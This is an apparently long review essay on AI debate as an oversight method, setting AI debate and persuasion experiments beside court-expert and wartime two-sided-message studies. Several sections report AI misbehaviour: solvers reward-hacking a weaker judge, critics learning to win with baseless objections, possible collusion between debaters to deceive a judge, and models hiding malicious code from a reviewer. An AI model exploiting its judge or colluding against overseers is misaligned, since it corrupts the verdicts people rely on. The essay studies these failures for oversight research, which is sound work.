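The corrective conversations that Costello and colleagues ran after the pro-conspiracy chats look like very successful rebuttals. Average belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails finished at 10%.

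But participants had first read a notice about the first AI's false claims, which in effect told them which side was lying. They didn't rate their belief again until after the second conversation, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the notice rather than the rebuttal.

The correcting model also received the full transcript of the first conversation and the secret instructions telling the first model to persuade, so it didn't have to work out that the first model had been instructed to argue its side. It had the last word as well, whereas a dishonest debater would have defended the invented evidence or moved on to a new claim.

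The false case may have kept some of its effect even after the correction. In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory ended up believing it about 6 points less, relative to where they started, than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. In the second study, the difference was nearly 10 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the correcting model was limited to rebutting particular false claims, while the debunking model could build a whole case.

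In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues gave the correcting conversation both to people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory and to people who had heard arguments against one. It reversed the effect of the arguments for a theory but not the effect of the arguments against. A debate needs corrections that weaken a mostly false case and spare a mostly true one. But the researchers describe the written warning only for people who had heard the case for a theory, and the conversations arguing against a theory presumably contained fewer claims to correct. A better test would drop the warning, let the first model respond to the correction, and vary which side spoke last.

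These corrections were meant to protect participants, and a notice that gives away the answer suits that purpose. They show that people can give up a belief they have just acquired. An opponent in a debate can't succeed unless people can do this, but it is far from enough to ensure success.

### Opposing experts in court

Courts have relied on opponents to expose bad arguments for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Daubert* (1993), the United States Supreme Court listed opposing expert testimony as one of the safeguards against junk science. Psychologists have used mock jurors to test whether an opposing expert makes people more sensitive to the quality of evidence or only more sceptical in general.

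In one study, 155 mock jurors read about a sexual assault trial in which the prosecution relied on an invalid comparison of hairs. Jurors became more likely to acquit when a defence expert explained the problem, while instructions from the judge had no effect. This is encouraging, but jurors would also have acquitted more often if the reply had made them distrust all forensic experts. To tell whether jurors recognised the flaw or just became more distrustful, researchers have to test the expert's reply against both valid and invalid evidence.

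In experiments on eyewitness testimony, hearing an expert explain why witnesses make mistakes has mostly made jurors more sceptical of witnesses. Ideally it would make them more sensitive to how well the witness could see, so that they put less trust in a witness who had a poor view and no less in one who had a good view. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, a review by Leippe and Eisenstadt found 12 such studies from before 1995. The expert made jurors more sceptical in 10 of them, and improved sensitivity in only two of the eight that could measure it.

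Cross-examination has sometimes done better. *Individual versus group decision making* reports that mock jurors became more sensitive to the quality of scientific evidence when a cross-examiner pointed out the flaws in the weaker expert's research. Cross-examination helped partly by making the jurors' discussions more productive, which may explain why some earlier experiments without deliberation found no such effect. A debate judge usually decides alone, although Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups correct their mistakes.

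In the experiment closest to a debate, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some read no opposing testimony, some read standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read testimony from a prosecution expert who specifically addressed the methods behind the defence's research. This direct reply should have helped jurors tell sound research from unsound research.

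Jurors who read an opposing expert became sceptical of expert testimony in general, rather than better at telling valid research from flawed research. They convicted more often than jurors who read only the defence expert, whether or not the defence's research was valid and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods. Levett ran three further studies, in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, to find out why the safeguard had failed. One likely reason is that jurors have no way to check a dispute about research methods, so distrusting both experts is a reasonable response when they disagree.

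## What happens when the advocates become more persuasive

Unlike expert witnesses, AI models become much more persuasive from one year to the next. In the 2025 political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. If debate works the same way, judges will do worse as debaters improve, and good results with current models will be a poor guide to results with later ones.

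Researchers have two main ways of making a model more persuasive. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N drafts of each argument, and a second model picks the one a judge would probably find most convincing. If a tenth of a model's drafts are unusually convincing, a batch of 16 has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% chance of containing at least one of them. Training instead changes the model so that it more often writes the kind of argument that has won before. Both methods favor arguments that convince the judge, whether or not they are true, and neither requires anyone to know the right answer.

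### Better debaters and better consultants

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested best-of-N sampling on questions about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. One model defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, both models wrote up to 150 words without seeing the opponent's argument for that round. In the one-sided format, a lone consultant got 300 words per round, so the judge read about as much as in a debate. Software checked every quotation against the story and labelled the genuine ones as verified.

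The table shows how often judges were right when GPT-4-Turbo argued with the best of 16 drafts.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |

In the final test with people, which produced 953 judgments, debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to judges' accuracy in debate. Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate between GPT-4 models, so these results were a marked improvement.

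Khan and colleagues then built 20 debaters from four models, with different numbers of drafts and sometimes a round of criticism and revision. They ranked the debaters in a tournament by how often each one won, then had each debater face a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had ranked higher. Stronger debaters were better at arguing for either answer, but they improved more at arguing for the right one. By contrast, judges became less accurate when a consultant had more drafts to choose from.

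The debate trend has two weaknesses. First, a debater's rank depended mostly on its underlying model, and a more capable model also understands the story better, so the judge may have benefited from the debater's better understanding as well as its better rhetoric. The trend did persist, though, among versions of the same model that differed only in the number of drafts. Second, the trend comes from AI judges, since people judged only the best-of-16 version in the final test. For human judges, the main evidence of a trend is still the inconclusive comparison between GPT-4 and university debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

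### Why the same skill can help debate and hurt consultancy

If consultants are assigned the correct answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with them is right only half the time. If the judge agrees with the consultant in a share w of sessions, and w is at least one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. That capped its accuracy at 60%, however well the consultants argued for the correct answer.

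Debate does not cap accuracy in this way. When a model debates a copy of itself, exactly one copy wins, so the model's overall win rate stays at 50% however persuasive it becomes. Accuracy depends on how often the copy arguing for the correct answer wins.

The toy model from earlier shows both trends at once. The numbers below are made up, the judge starts with no opinion, and the rebuttal gain is zero.

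| | Weaker advocates | Stronger advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the true case (T) | 2 | 4 |
| Pull of the false case (F) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Judge right after hearing only the honest advocate | 88% | 98% |
| Judge right after hearing only the dishonest advocate | 27% | 8% |
| Average accuracy in assigned consultancy | 57% | 53% |
| Accuracy in debate | 73% | 82% |

The honest consultant was already convincing the judge 88% of the time, so it had much less room to improve than the dishonest one. As a result, the judge became less accurate under consultancy. Khan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Because developers train models to be helpful and honest, the models start out much better at defending right answers than wrong ones, so picking the best of several drafts helps more when they defend wrong answers.

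Debate accuracy in the toy model depends only on T − F, which rose from 1 to 1.5. If the pull of the false case (F) had grown more than the pull of the true case (T), debate accuracy would have fallen too. We therefore can't predict whether debate accuracy will rise or fall from a persuasion study that finds models getting better at arguing for false claims. We would also need to know whether they are improving even faster at arguing for true ones.

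### Verified quotations and reluctant liars

Khan and colleagues' advocates could prove what the story said, which plausibly explains why they improved faster at arguing for the truth than for falsehoods. To see how much this mattered, the researchers let the advocates use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

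Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations. With a quotation checker, the most convincing draft may often be the one with the most real evidence, so selecting for persuasiveness also selects for information. Khan and colleagues point out that without a checker, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. People who talked to a model that could invent evidence for a conspiracy theory were in a similar position to that judge.

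The test of quotations used only one level of persuasiveness, the best of 16 drafts. It shows that judges do worse without quotations, but not whether more persuasive debaters would still help judges who don't have them.

The models may also have argued badly for wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the prompts. GPT-4o was similarly reluctant to promote conspiracy theories when told to be accurate. Some of the truth's advantage may therefore come from training the models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

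*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports an advantage for answers the model believes, which would favor the true answer only when the model is right. The experiment used subjective questions, as Carro and colleagues note, so it can't show how often the model is right.

### Training a model to win debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used training instead of best-of-N sampling, again with hidden stories and verified quotations. A small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the program played out the debate from both. The model was then trained, without being told which answers were right, to favor the kind of speech that left the judge more confident in its side.

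Off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo was too agreeable a judge, siding with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had any training in persuasion. The researchers therefore also retrained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made it better calibrated and more accurate.

The debater's estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% to 67% during training, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultant went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but judge accuracy showed no clear trend. So the decline that Khan and colleagues found in consultancy isn't inevitable, and it probably happened partly because their judge accepted consultants' claims too readily.

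After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer than before, although this drop was barely statistically significant. Nearly everything the trained consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge the models had never trained against. Versions of the debater that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultant the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the original judge. Training against an opponent apparently made such habits less rewarding. But a gain of 4 points from a small model, on questions where judges could trust the quotations, is modest support for using debate to train much stronger systems.

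### When the judge improves as well

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many pairings of judges and debaters of different abilities. It scored both with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge when they debated. The pattern was similar on story questions and logic problems. On a set of yes/no questions, performance in either role changed little with capability.

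The flat line for debaters is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' result, since it suggests that more capable debaters don't help the judge either. Engels and colleagues expected it, because improvements on the two sides of a debate tend to offset each other. They still consider the result promising, because it suggests that a model specialised in oversight could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. When they studied a contest in which models hid malicious code from a reviewer, the side trying to evade oversight gained more from greater ability.

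"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also estimates what would happen if each model oversaw a slightly stronger one, in a chain leading up to a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer. With the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 9% to 14% in the other three contests. The rates would fall further for stronger systems.

More capable models make better judges, which helps if the judge is a model that developers can upgrade, but people don't become better judges with each new release. A weak judge may also gain little from a debate, however skilled the debaters are. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above some minimum level of capability. The estimates by Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

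### Training a solver against a weaker judge

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly assigned the debaters' answers and tested whether the judge picked the right one. Developers who use debate for training care more about whether the model itself learns to answer correctly. One way to train a model is to have a weaker AI judge score its answers and reward it for high scores. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to persuade the judge by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of learning to answer more accurately.

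In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition-style maths problems. The solver was a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems by itself and didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. This baseline is the trained open consultant that Roger had proposed as a tougher comparison for debate. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic. The critic's reward was 1 − r, where r was the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solver.

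The researchers tracked how well the verdicts matched the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects.

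Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions exploited the judge in the same way. With a critic, the judge's MCC took much longer to fall, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the answer key.

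A two-point gain is small, and the published 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadiness matters more than the gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. The safest method is therefore one where training too long does little harm.

Some of debate's steadiness may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the size of each training update to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that learns more slowly might simply take longer to start exploiting the judge. But both players seem to have largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Training the baseline at the same slower pace would be a fairer test.

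Another result may help explain why persuasiveness increases more than accuracy. A solver trained on the answer key did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The solvers trained to convince the judge had a smaller gap between the rewards they earned on practised and new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific, so a model that learns what convinces a judge can use it on new problems too.

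### How strong the critic needs to be

A critic doesn't need much skill to help. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, applied best-of-N sampling to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with weaker judges. On a set of programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite from up to 20 drafts made the solver less accurate, but adding a critic reversed the decline. Even without a critic, the same method raised accuracy by 20 points on grid puzzles, so selecting for persuasiveness doesn't always reduce accuracy.

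Choosing the most damaging of several critiques made no detectable difference compared with using an ordinary one. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on each side getting better at exposing the other's mistakes. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic, one that didn't learn alongside the solver, was no better than having no critic. The amount of optimization pressure on the solver may explain the disagreement. A solver can learn to get past a particular critic over a long training run, but not by only picking its best draft. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its selection may have been too mild to show the benefit of a better critic, and its main analysis covered only 28 questions.

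With Kenton and colleagues' normal judge, a reply from the solver made no difference. The reply helped once they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was most reliable with a critique and a reply, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With both, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critic.

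### When the critic learns to persuade

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems at about the same time, but their results were less reassuring. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse as training went on. The problems were easier, and the starting model could already solve most of them, which may have made it harder for a critic to win honestly.

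A solver can improve even while the critic is misleading its judge, because training depends on which solutions score higher, not on whether each verdict is right. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is then rejecting most right solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues also found that, without a word limit, their critic soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge. They capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They believe that debate training with current models will end in exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players.

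Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. The standard instructions were to confirm right solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, right or wrong. With the weakened judge, it relied mainly on misleading claims. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

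The researchers then used the answer key to change the critic's incentives. When they rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. Either way, the critic learned to recognise whether a solution was right more easily than it learned to convince a weaker judge. Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one assumes that the judge can follow the refutation.

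The tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy reappears when there is an opponent, but mostly in the critic. Solvers with a critic generally held their accuracy or improved, while critics that trained for long enough learned to persuade the judge of things that weren't true. A developer who uses debate only for training can discard the critic afterwards and keep the better solver. An auditor who has to act on the verdict can't discard the critic, and a persuasive one can lead her to reject a right answer.

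## Experiments with two-sided and competing messages

Psychologists were testing how people respond to both sides of a question decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Their experiments use two arrangements. In a two-sided message, one source argues for a conclusion and also mentions the arguments against it, with or without refuting them. Competing messages come from different sources that argue for opposite conclusions. For example, an estate agent gives a two-sided message by admitting that a house stands on a noisy road and then pointing out its low price. If the buyer also hears from a neighbour who is trying to stop the sale, the buyer is getting competing messages.

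Only competing messages resemble a debate, because in a two-sided message one writer decides which objections to mention and how forcefully to put them, and no opponent can reply.

### Two radio programmes about the Pacific war

In early 1945 the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic that the war would end soon. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, who did research for the War Department, compared two radio programmes that addressed this concern. They published the results in 1949, and Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) reprints them.

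Both programmes concluded that beating Japan would take at least two years after the end of the war in Europe. The one-sided programme spent 15 minutes on the difficulties, such as the distances involved and the large Japanese army that American troops had yet to meet. The two-sided programme had the same material plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses.

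The researchers surveyed the men a week beforehand, under the pretext of a general opinion poll. Then 214 men heard each programme and 197 heard neither. The table gives the net share of men who raised their estimate of how long the war would last by at least half a year, after subtracting the change among those who heard neither programme.

| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
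|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

About three quarters of the men began by expecting a shorter war, so the overall effects were roughly 40% and 42%. Mentioning the other side made the programme more persuasive to men who disagreed and less persuasive to men who already agreed. The most extreme result came from men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. The one-sided programme lengthened the estimates of a net 64% of them, while the two-sided one had no such effect (−3%). The group was small, but the researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps some of these men had never considered the American advantages until the two-sided programme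 listed them.

Japan surrendered in August 1945, a little over three months after V-E Day. The men classed as "unfavorable" were therefore right, and the two-sided programme moved them away from the truth more effectively than the one-sided programme did. A soldier who raised his estimate from six months to a year was still right that the war would last less than two years, but his estimate had become less accurate.

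Nobody involved was lying. Most military experts thought the evidence pointed to a long war, and the atomic bomb was still secret. Even a fair debate in April 1945 might have reached the wrong verdict, because a judge can only weigh the evidence the advocates have.

Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on it. An opponent could have raised the point. When the researchers asked what was missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided programme mentioned Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version. Listeners are apparently less forgiving of an omission when the speaker claims to cover both sides.

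The omission may also have made the two-sided programme less persuasive. Its lead over the one-sided programme was 7 points among optimistic men who counted on Soviet help and 16 points among the other optimists. But these groups had only 66 to 86 men each, so the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance. The Soviet Union did enter the war in August, a week before Japan announced its surrender. A second broadcaster arguing for a short war would have had good reason to raise the possibility.

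### Preparing an audience for the opponent

A two-sided message can also protect a conclusion against counter-arguments that people hear later. *The Communication* (Cohen, 1964) describes an experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) on the claim that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. Some participants heard a one-sided case for this claim and others a two-sided one. A week later, half of each group heard a counter-argument. The two versions had worked equally well on people who didn't hear the counter-argument, but people who did hear it held on to their new opinion better if they had heard the two-sided version.

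Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that exposes the body to a weakened germ. The inoculated listeners were resisting a counter-argument that was largely correct, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

A dishonest debater can use the same tactic. If it can guess the honest side's best point, it can raise a weak version of it first and explain it away. The honest debater then has to revive an argument that the judge thinks she has already dealt with. An honest debater can also do this to false arguments, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the tactic works better for either side.

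There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. The counter-argument mostly elaborated objections that the two-sided version had already raised, so the result is weak evidence about how listeners respond to unexpected objections. Cohen also reports the psychologist Leon Festinger's suggestion that the two-sided version may have started discussions among the listeners during the week. Their resistance might then have come from having settled on a view with their friends.

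Later work suggests when a speaker will want to mention the other side. Mentioning facts that support the opposing view weakens a message if the audience didn't know them, but leaving out such facts also weakens it if the audience did. In a debate experiment with a hidden text, the judge knows almost none of the relevant facts, so a lone dishonest consultant has good reason to leave out those that hurt its case. If it faces an opponent who is likely to bring them up, it does better to mention them itself and offer an excuse.

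### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

In these experiments, raising opposing arguments made a message more persuasive only when the speaker also refuted them. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared versions of 17 messages. The most persuasive version raised the opposing arguments and refuted them. The one-sided version came second, and the version that raised the opposing arguments without refuting them came last. Jackson and Allen had found the same order in an earlier meta-analysis of many experiments.

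O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis is much larger, covering 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that refuted the other side were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned the other side were no more credible and slightly less persuasive.

The effects are small. Across all topics, persuasion had an average correlation of about 0.08 with refuting the other side and about −0.05 with merely mentioning it. If half of all listeners end up persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of those who heard the refutation were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who heard the one-sided version. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader can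 make, including this one, and concludes that such choices usually matter little. Specifying the conditions in which a choice should help didn't make its effect dependable. That is a reason to be wary of the neat pattern in the wartime results, which come from one topic and one Army camp.

All of this research tests which message persuades more. A finding that refuting opposing arguments makes a message more persuasive is useful to anyone arguing for a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Nobody in these studies gets to challenge the refutation.

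The finding on credibility should worry anyone who relies on a single AI adviser. An adviser that raises objections and answers them looks fair, but it can choose only objections it can answer. A balanced tone is therefore poor evidence that it has told the user everything important. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to guess whether an advocate has picked easy objections, because the opponent has an incentive to raise the hard ones.

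### When opposing frames cancel

Political scientists have done most of the research on competing messages. They usually study frames, which present an issue by emphasising one consideration over others. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a public rally, and 85% were in favour when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety.

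Because real political arguments seldom go unanswered, Sniderman and Theriault also gave people both considerations at once. The frames then lost most of their influence, and answers depended more on the values people already held. The researchers found a similar pattern on government help for the poor. The single-frame results alone would make public opinion look almost infinitely pliable, and one-sided persuasion studies give a similar impression.

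Sniderman and Theriault welcomed this result. Someone who cares more about order than about free expression probably should oppose the rally, and hearing both sides helped her reach the view that matched her values. The same result would be worrying for a factual question, because people who started out wrong would stay wrong.

### When the stronger frame wins

Chong and Druckman (2007) extended these experiments by varying how strong the frames were, how often people saw them and whether they also saw the opposing frame. One issue was a proposal to limit urban growth. Strong arguments included that it would preserve open space, in favour, and that it would raise housing costs, against.

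Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to that of people who had read neither. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong frame had more influence on opinion, even if people had seen the weak one twice. So repetition didn't make up for a weak frame, at least over a few messages.

Chong and Druckman measured the strength of each argument beforehand by asking other people how effective they found it. A strong frame is therefore one that people find convincing, and Chong and Druckman warn that it may rest on exaggeration or outright falsehood. They found that arguments people find convincing on their own tend to beat arguments people don't, which does not by itself show that the better argument wins. In the log-odds example, one would expect this result from adding the two pulls without any rebuttal gain.

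They also found that a weak frame sometimes backfired when it appeared alongside a strong opposing one. People moved further towards the strong side than if they had heard only that side, so the effects of competing frames don't always simply add up. Apparently people took the weak argument as a sign that its side had nothing better to offer.

If a false answer forces its advocate to use visibly poor arguments, a debate judge could learn something from those arguments even if no one refutes them. But arguments for false answers don't always look poor. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the case for their theory as stronger than the case against it.

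We can also learn only so much from cancellation on these issues, because no fact settles whether open space is worth higher housing costs. Neither side can show that the other is wrong, so even a perfect exchange of arguments might leave opinion evenly divided. On a factual question, one side may have evidence that the other can't explain, and we can't tell from the framing experiments how an audience would respond to it.

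### Order and delay

In 1925 the psychologist Lund concluded from a study of college students that when people hear two opposing sides, the first has the advantage, and he called this a law. Hovland and Mandell later tried to reproduce his result with two communicators arguing opposite sides. Half the audience heard one side first, and half heard the other first. Cohen recounts that a few of their groups favoured the side they heard first, but most favoured the second.

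A later experiment found one condition in which the first side does gain an advantage. The researchers presented one side of an issue, then asked half the participants to write down their opinion for publication and the other half to write theirs anonymously. When the opposing side followed, it had less effect on the participants who had written for publication. Writing an opinion anonymously did not reduce the opposing side's effect.

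That is mildly reassuring about debate experiments, in which judges often state a view before and after the debate, because a private rating probably doesn't make a judge less willing to change her mind. But a reviewer who has already told her colleagues that an AI system's answer is sound may be harder for a critic to persuade, however good the criticism is.

Chong and Druckman (2010) studied longer gaps between opposing messages. Messages that people received at the same time neutralised each other, as in the earlier experiments. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message had more stable opinions and gave that message more weight.

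Both patterns are a problem for truth-finding, because the order of the messages has nothing to do with which side is right. A debate avoids the effects of delay by presenting both sides to the judge in one sitting. This is one reason to be careful when comparing debate with ordinary life, where someone may hear a chatbot's false claim in March and the correction in May. The correction may seem very effective if the claim's influence has faded by then, but it may have little effect if the person thought hard about the claim and came to believe it.

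### Answering a science denier

The experiments in Schmid and Betsch (2019) come closer to debate, because one speaker directly answered another. Participants followed a public discussion in which somebody denied a scientific finding, usually about vaccination. In some versions nobody answered, and in others an advocate for science replied in one of two ways. A topic rebuttal gave the facts, for instance on how safe vaccines are. A technique rebuttal named the rhetorical trick, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medical product is.

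The denier did the most harm when nobody replied, lowering people's opinion of vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one.

A debater needs to know the subject to give a topic rebuttal, but only a short list of common tricks to give a technique rebuttal. If technique rebuttals work about as well, an honest debater might not need to know every fact that its opponent could distort. Technique rebuttals might also help a judge who can't check the facts, since she can often see for herself that somebody is demanding the impossible.

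However, the advocate for science was always right. Nobody tested what happens when a denier uses the same moves against an accurate speaker, such as accusing her of cherry-picking studies or relying on false experts. These accusations are easy to make, and deniers often make them. If they work equally well against accurate and inaccurate speakers, technique rebuttals only make audiences more sceptical of whoever spoke first. The experiments with opposing expert witnesses in court give some reason to expect this.

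The researchers also measured attitudes and intentions rather than beliefs about facts. Someone can know that a vaccine is safe and still put off getting it, or can distrust it slightly less after a rebuttal but still think it is dangerous.

### One model explaining both verdicts

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an early experiment with a language model that measured how accurately 80 online workers fact-checked claims with different kinds of help. Some used a search engine. Others read a model's explanation of why it judged the claim true or false. In a third, contrastive format, people read two explanations from the model, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false.

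People who read a single explanation were about as accurate as those who used the search engine, and faster. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Seeing both explanations reduced this over-reliance, but people did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

So the second explanation protected people from being misled but didn't clearly make them better at finding the answer. If they resisted wrong explanations more often and their overall accuracy hardly changed, they probably also accepted right explanations less often. That would mean they became more sceptical of the model but no more able to tell which explanation was better. However, the whole experiment had only 80 people, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

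People given both the search results and the model's explanation did no better than people given the search results alone. Most of the benefit seems to have come from evidence that people could read for themselves, as it did when Parrish and colleagues let their judges see passages from the story.

The contrastive format lies between a two-sided message and competing messages. One model wrote both explanations, but each supported a different verdict and neither had the last word. The explanations did not respond to each other, so the format is close to the double consultancy that researchers later tried with AI judges. The model is also far weaker than current ones and may have written a poor explanation for the wrong verdict. In more recent experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, people read two AI advocates that answered each other, and accuracy rose.

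### What to expect from a debate

This research is hard to apply to debate mainly because so little of it measures accuracy. The table shows which questions had a right answer.

| Question | Source of the other side | Right answer? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the Pacific war would last | Same speaker | Yes, but unknown at the time | Change in estimates |
| Whether Russia could soon build atomic bombs | Same speaker, then a later counter-argument | Yes, but unknown at the time | Change in opinion |
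| Whether to allow a hate group's rally | An opposing frame | No | Support for the rally |
| Whether to limit urban growth | An opposing frame | No | Support for the limits |
| Whether to get vaccinated | An advocate for science | Yes, for the factual claims involved | Attitudes and intentions |
| Whether a factual claim is true | Same model, arguing for each verdict | Yes | Accuracy |

The best-supported prediction is that competing messages will change people's opinions less than a one-sided message would. The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this, since fewer judges changed their answers in debate than in consultancy. This is encouraging for anyone worried that AI models will push large numbers of people into false beliefs, provided those people actually hear both sides.

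Smaller shifts in opinion don't make people more accurate, though. Accuracy rises only if most of the judges who change their minds were wrong to begin with. That happened in the COVID-19 debates, but the framing experiments gave no reason to expect it. Chong and Druckman's strong frames would have persuaded people more than weak ones whether or not they were true, and people who heard both frames about the rally relied on values they already had.

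These experiments do not count against debate either, because in most of them the two sides never answered each other and the audience had no way to check a disputed claim. Schmid and Betsch did include a reply, but only from the side telling the truth. Letting the denier sometimes rebut the scientist would make the experiment a much better test of debate and would need no new technology.

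## The judge's incentives, warnings and time

A debate judge may be harder to fool than a survey participant even before an opponent speaks. She may be rewarded for a right answer, know that an advocate could be lying, and have longer to think. If these advantages protect her, persuasion studies exaggerate how well a liar would do in a debate, and the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that a judge is like someone in a persuasion study, is false.

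### Paying people to be right

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with a reward for correct answers. (An earlier version of the study listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, illusions or future events. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. The partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew only that the partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web.

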